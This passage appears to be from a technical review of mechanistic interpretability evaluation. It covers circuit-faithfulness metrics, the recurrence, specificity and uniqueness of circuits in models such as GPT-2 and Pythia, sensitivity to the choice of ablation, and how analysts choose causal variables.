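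The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the same models, prompts and counterfactual prompts. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Its models are GPT-2 small, three larger language models, and one that the researchers trained to contain a known IOI circuit.

One track of the benchmark tests methods that find the components and connections behind a task. It starts from a ratio, where m is the logit difference, N the whole model and ∅ the model with everything ablated:

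f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A method has to supply circuits of many sizes. If C_k is its circuit with a share k of the model's connections, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards finding whatever helps the model with the task. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is best at 0 and rewards matching the model, including the parts that make it worse. If f were 0.6 over half the range and 1.4 over the other half, CPR would be 1, as for a perfect match, but CMD would be 0.4.

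Because k is the proportion of all connections that a circuit includes, circuits with more than a tenth of the connections account for 90 per cent of the range. Circuits small enough for a person to study therefore have little influence on either score.

The other track tests methods for finding the part of a hidden vector that realises a given variable, such as whether an addition carries a one.

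The methods that did best on circuits either estimate each component's effect from gradients or train a mask over the components. On variables, distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features were no better than neurons, meaning the vector's ordinary coordinates. Distributed alignment search succeeds partly because it trains on the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. The SAE result is more surprising, and is evidence that features a reader can describe are not necessarily good units for intervening on a variable that a researcher has picked in advance. Those features may still correspond to variables that researchers have not tested.

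### Units that recur and units that are specific

A unit should also transfer to other prompts. This can mean that a patch carries the same information into a new prompt, which the heads in Quirke's experiments mostly failed to do. It can also mean that the same units matter from one prompt to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measures this second kind of transfer on six tasks and five models. For each prompt i, C_i is the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. The task's circuit S consists of the units that appear in C_i for at least half the prompts.

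reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

They also checked whether a circuit belongs to its own task. With Δ(A, B) for the fall in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit for task B,

specificity gap = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B

They used two ways of estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP, which both avoid patching every unit separately.

| Unit | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
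|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The two criteria, recurrence and specificity, conflict. The large units recur, but ablating a task's own circuit harms the task hardly more than ablating another task's circuit does. The neurons are specific to their task but mostly change from prompt to prompt. SAE features in Gemma-2 2B didn't resolve the conflict, since they recurred only slightly more often than neurons and were about as specific.

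These figures are weaker evidence about attention than they appear. The neuron circuits contain no attention, and the circuits of large units consist largely of MLP blocks, which made up more than 90 per cent of them in the two Gemma models under EAP-IG. In Llama-3.2-3B, only three of the 17 components common to all six tasks were heads, and one of those was an attention sink. Comparing whole heads with their queries or singular directions might give different results.

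Low specificity is not always a fault. Li and Subramani suggest that models may reuse the same operations for many tasks. An induction head that helps with names, code and translation should fail a specificity test. That is acceptable if the goal is to explain induction, but not if the goal is to change one behaviour without affecting others.

### Many circuits for one copying task

Uniqueness is the criterion that another method, sample or random seed should find the same units. Li and Subramani's results often failed this criterion, because their two estimation methods disagreed about the same task. For large units, circuits from the two methods had a Jaccard index (the number of members two sets share divided by the number that appear in either) of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

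Bayat Makou and colleagues tested uniqueness on a copying task close to induction. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. The model has to give the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of them. In five Pythia models, they searched for a circuit three times under each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

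The units were connections between components. The search removed a connection if replacing the value it carried with the value from a prompt without the repetition changed the model's predictions by less than a set threshold.

The circuits varied a lot. In Pythia-1.4B, the Jaccard index averaged 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable, so one might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by slightly different mechanisms.

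The researchers then tested what the differing connections do by starting with the connections found under all five conditions, adding those found under only one condition, and measuring how much accuracy rose.

transfer efficiency = average rise under the other conditions / rise under the condition where the search found them

In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 under their own condition and by 0.733 under the other conditions, an efficiency of 97 per cent. Connections that looked specific to rare words helped with common words nearly as much. In the four larger models, the connections found under at least three conditions were enough to close at least 99 per cent of the gap between the core and the full circuit.

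Minimality can also conflict with uniqueness. If two connections can do the same job, a search for a small circuit drops one, and tiny differences between prompts can decide which. Keeping both would make the result more repeatable but larger. When three searches used different prompts within one band of Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other searches' prompts as on its own.

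The searches differed on many connections but consistently found the heads that carry out the standard mechanism. All 25 heads in Pythia-1.4B with the induction attention pattern belonged to the core. In the models above 70 million parameters, such heads also had stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in their layers did.

But a list of heads can hide missing connections. Keeping only the core's own connections in Pythia-1.4B gave an accuracy of 0.12. Keeping every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the core raised accuracy by 0.85, and most of that improvement came from connections outside the core.

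To check that their circuit search could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the search found the difference. The negative result for word frequency is still limited, because the search treats a connection as one unit at all positions and so can't detect mechanisms that differ only in the positions at which they act.

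### Scores that change with the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warned in 2024, in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*, that faithfulness scores are sensitive to how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues' later results agree. The table gives the rise in accuracy from adding the same connections to the same core under three kinds of ablation:

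| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 | 0.127 | 0.401 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.001 | 0.361 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.004 | 0.141 |

Even the ranking of the methods changes between models. With zero ablation, the larger models stay close to chance no matter what the researchers add, so the near-zero rises are weak evidence about the connections.

The choice of ablation method also affects how strongly these experiments support the claim that the connections aren't specialised. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections' advantage under their own condition was 0.023 with resample ablation and 0.048 with mean ablation. In Pythia-410M, it was 0.016 and 0.068. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the advantage was not statistically significant in any model under mean ablation. Since mean ablation gave higher estimates for the larger models, the lack of significance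 is more a reason for uncertainty about specialisation than evidence against it.

A comparison of units that holds under several kinds of ablation deserves more trust than any single score. Li and Subramani, for example, repeated their experiments with mean instead of zero ablation and found the same contrast between large units and neurons.

### Ties and chance overlap

The rule for comparing circuits can matter as much as the rule for finding them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in the formal language Lean. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75 per cent of its weights held at zero. They ranked each model's 1,024 heads by how many of the circuit's attention connections passed through them and took the top ten.

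On problems that both models solved, the two sets had a Jaccard index of 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the ranking placed tied heads in the order the program listed them. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.028. The circuits and scores had not changed, so nearly all the apparent agreement had come from the order of the list.

A high overlap between repeated extractions can mean little unless it is compared with chance. Repeated extractions on a single model produced groups of connections that overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random sets of the same size in the sparse model overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

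Sheng and Fu also represented the inputs to each head's queries and keys either as one shared kind of node or as two separate kinds. The choice changed the share of nodes in the circuits by at most 0.024 on average at their main setting, and didn't change how three training conditions ranked by circuit size. This is reassuring for claims about size, but it doesn't show that the circuits contained the same components. Merging queries with keys would also still hide which side of the match an earlier head affects.

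They recommend reporting the kind of graph, the extraction rule and threshold, how ties are handled, the random baseline, and whether queries and keys are separate.

### Legibility and cost

A unit is legible if a person can correctly describe what it responds to or what it does. Researchers often use a language model to score legibility, as Franco and colleagues did for ACC++ signals. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, cite evidence that such scores can be high even for random structure, so the scores need to be compared with a random baseline. They also point out that predicting when a feature is active does not establish what it causes. For example, the description "token following a name" could be accurate for a component that no later head reads.

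The compute required depends mainly on the number of units. The models in Li and Subramani's study have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but at least 229,376 MLP neurons. Pythia-410M has 80,581 connections between components. Bayat Makou and colleagues' full extraction took about 736 GPU-hours, which limited them to three circuits for each model and condition. Compute therefore limits how well researchers can check whether a circuit is unique.

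Gradient estimates take much less compute, but the circuits they produce can be less accurate. In the four larger Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits kept only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from the slower search kept 79 to 99 per cent. Such attribution methods rank near the top of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. That is compatible with the Pythia results, because the benchmark measures logit differences and gives most weight to large circuits, whereas the Pythia circuits contained only about 3 to 12 per cent of the connections.

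### Variables chosen by the analyst

None of these criteria supplies the variable that a unit is supposed to realise. Some critics conclude that causal claims about language models rest on a subjective choice. Causal inference needs well-defined variables, and its mathematics can't provide them. For instance, the effect of obesity on mortality depends on whether people lose weight through diet, surgery or illness, so a researcher has to specify which one the question is about. Researchers likewise came up with the variable "the position to copy from". Intervening on directions instead of heads makes the unit finer but doesn't show that the variable is the right one.

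Researchers who learn the units from data still have to choose the data, the training objective and the kind of map between activations and variables. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, a researcher who allows any map can align any network with any algorithm, in which case causal abstraction rules out nothing. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, but that restriction is also a choice. On this view, the best they can do is describe their variables clearly enough for others to check them against examples.

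Joshi and colleagues accept that the evidence often fits several explanations and propose limiting each claim to what the interventions support. A researcher should state the quantity the experiment estimates, the interventions it uses, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that would produce the same results. For a patch of an induction head's output, the quantity is the average change in the logit difference, and the intervention is the patch between prompts of a given form. The equivalence class includes both the standard circuit and the position-based one. Path patching can distinguish between these two circuits, so it makes the class smaller.

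By this standard, a successful patch shows that changing a unit changes the output on the tested prompts, but not that the unit is necessary or the only mechanism. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They judged this partly from verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, so the figure measures how claims are worded, not how many findings are wrong.

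They also argue that how unique a decomposition needs to be depends on its purpose. Finding the right subspace may be enough to steer a model, even if another method would divide that subspace along different directions, but editing one piece of knowledge requires finding the individual elements.

This answers part of the objection. The researcher still chooses the variable, but the model determines whether patching the attention pattern makes it favour "seven" or "door", and anyone can repeat the test. However, the result doesn't support claims about variables that the experiment never varied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic, which nobody can tell apart without texts in which one changes and the other stays the same. Similarly, a researcher who tests an induction head only on repeated random words will not discover that it also matches rhymes.
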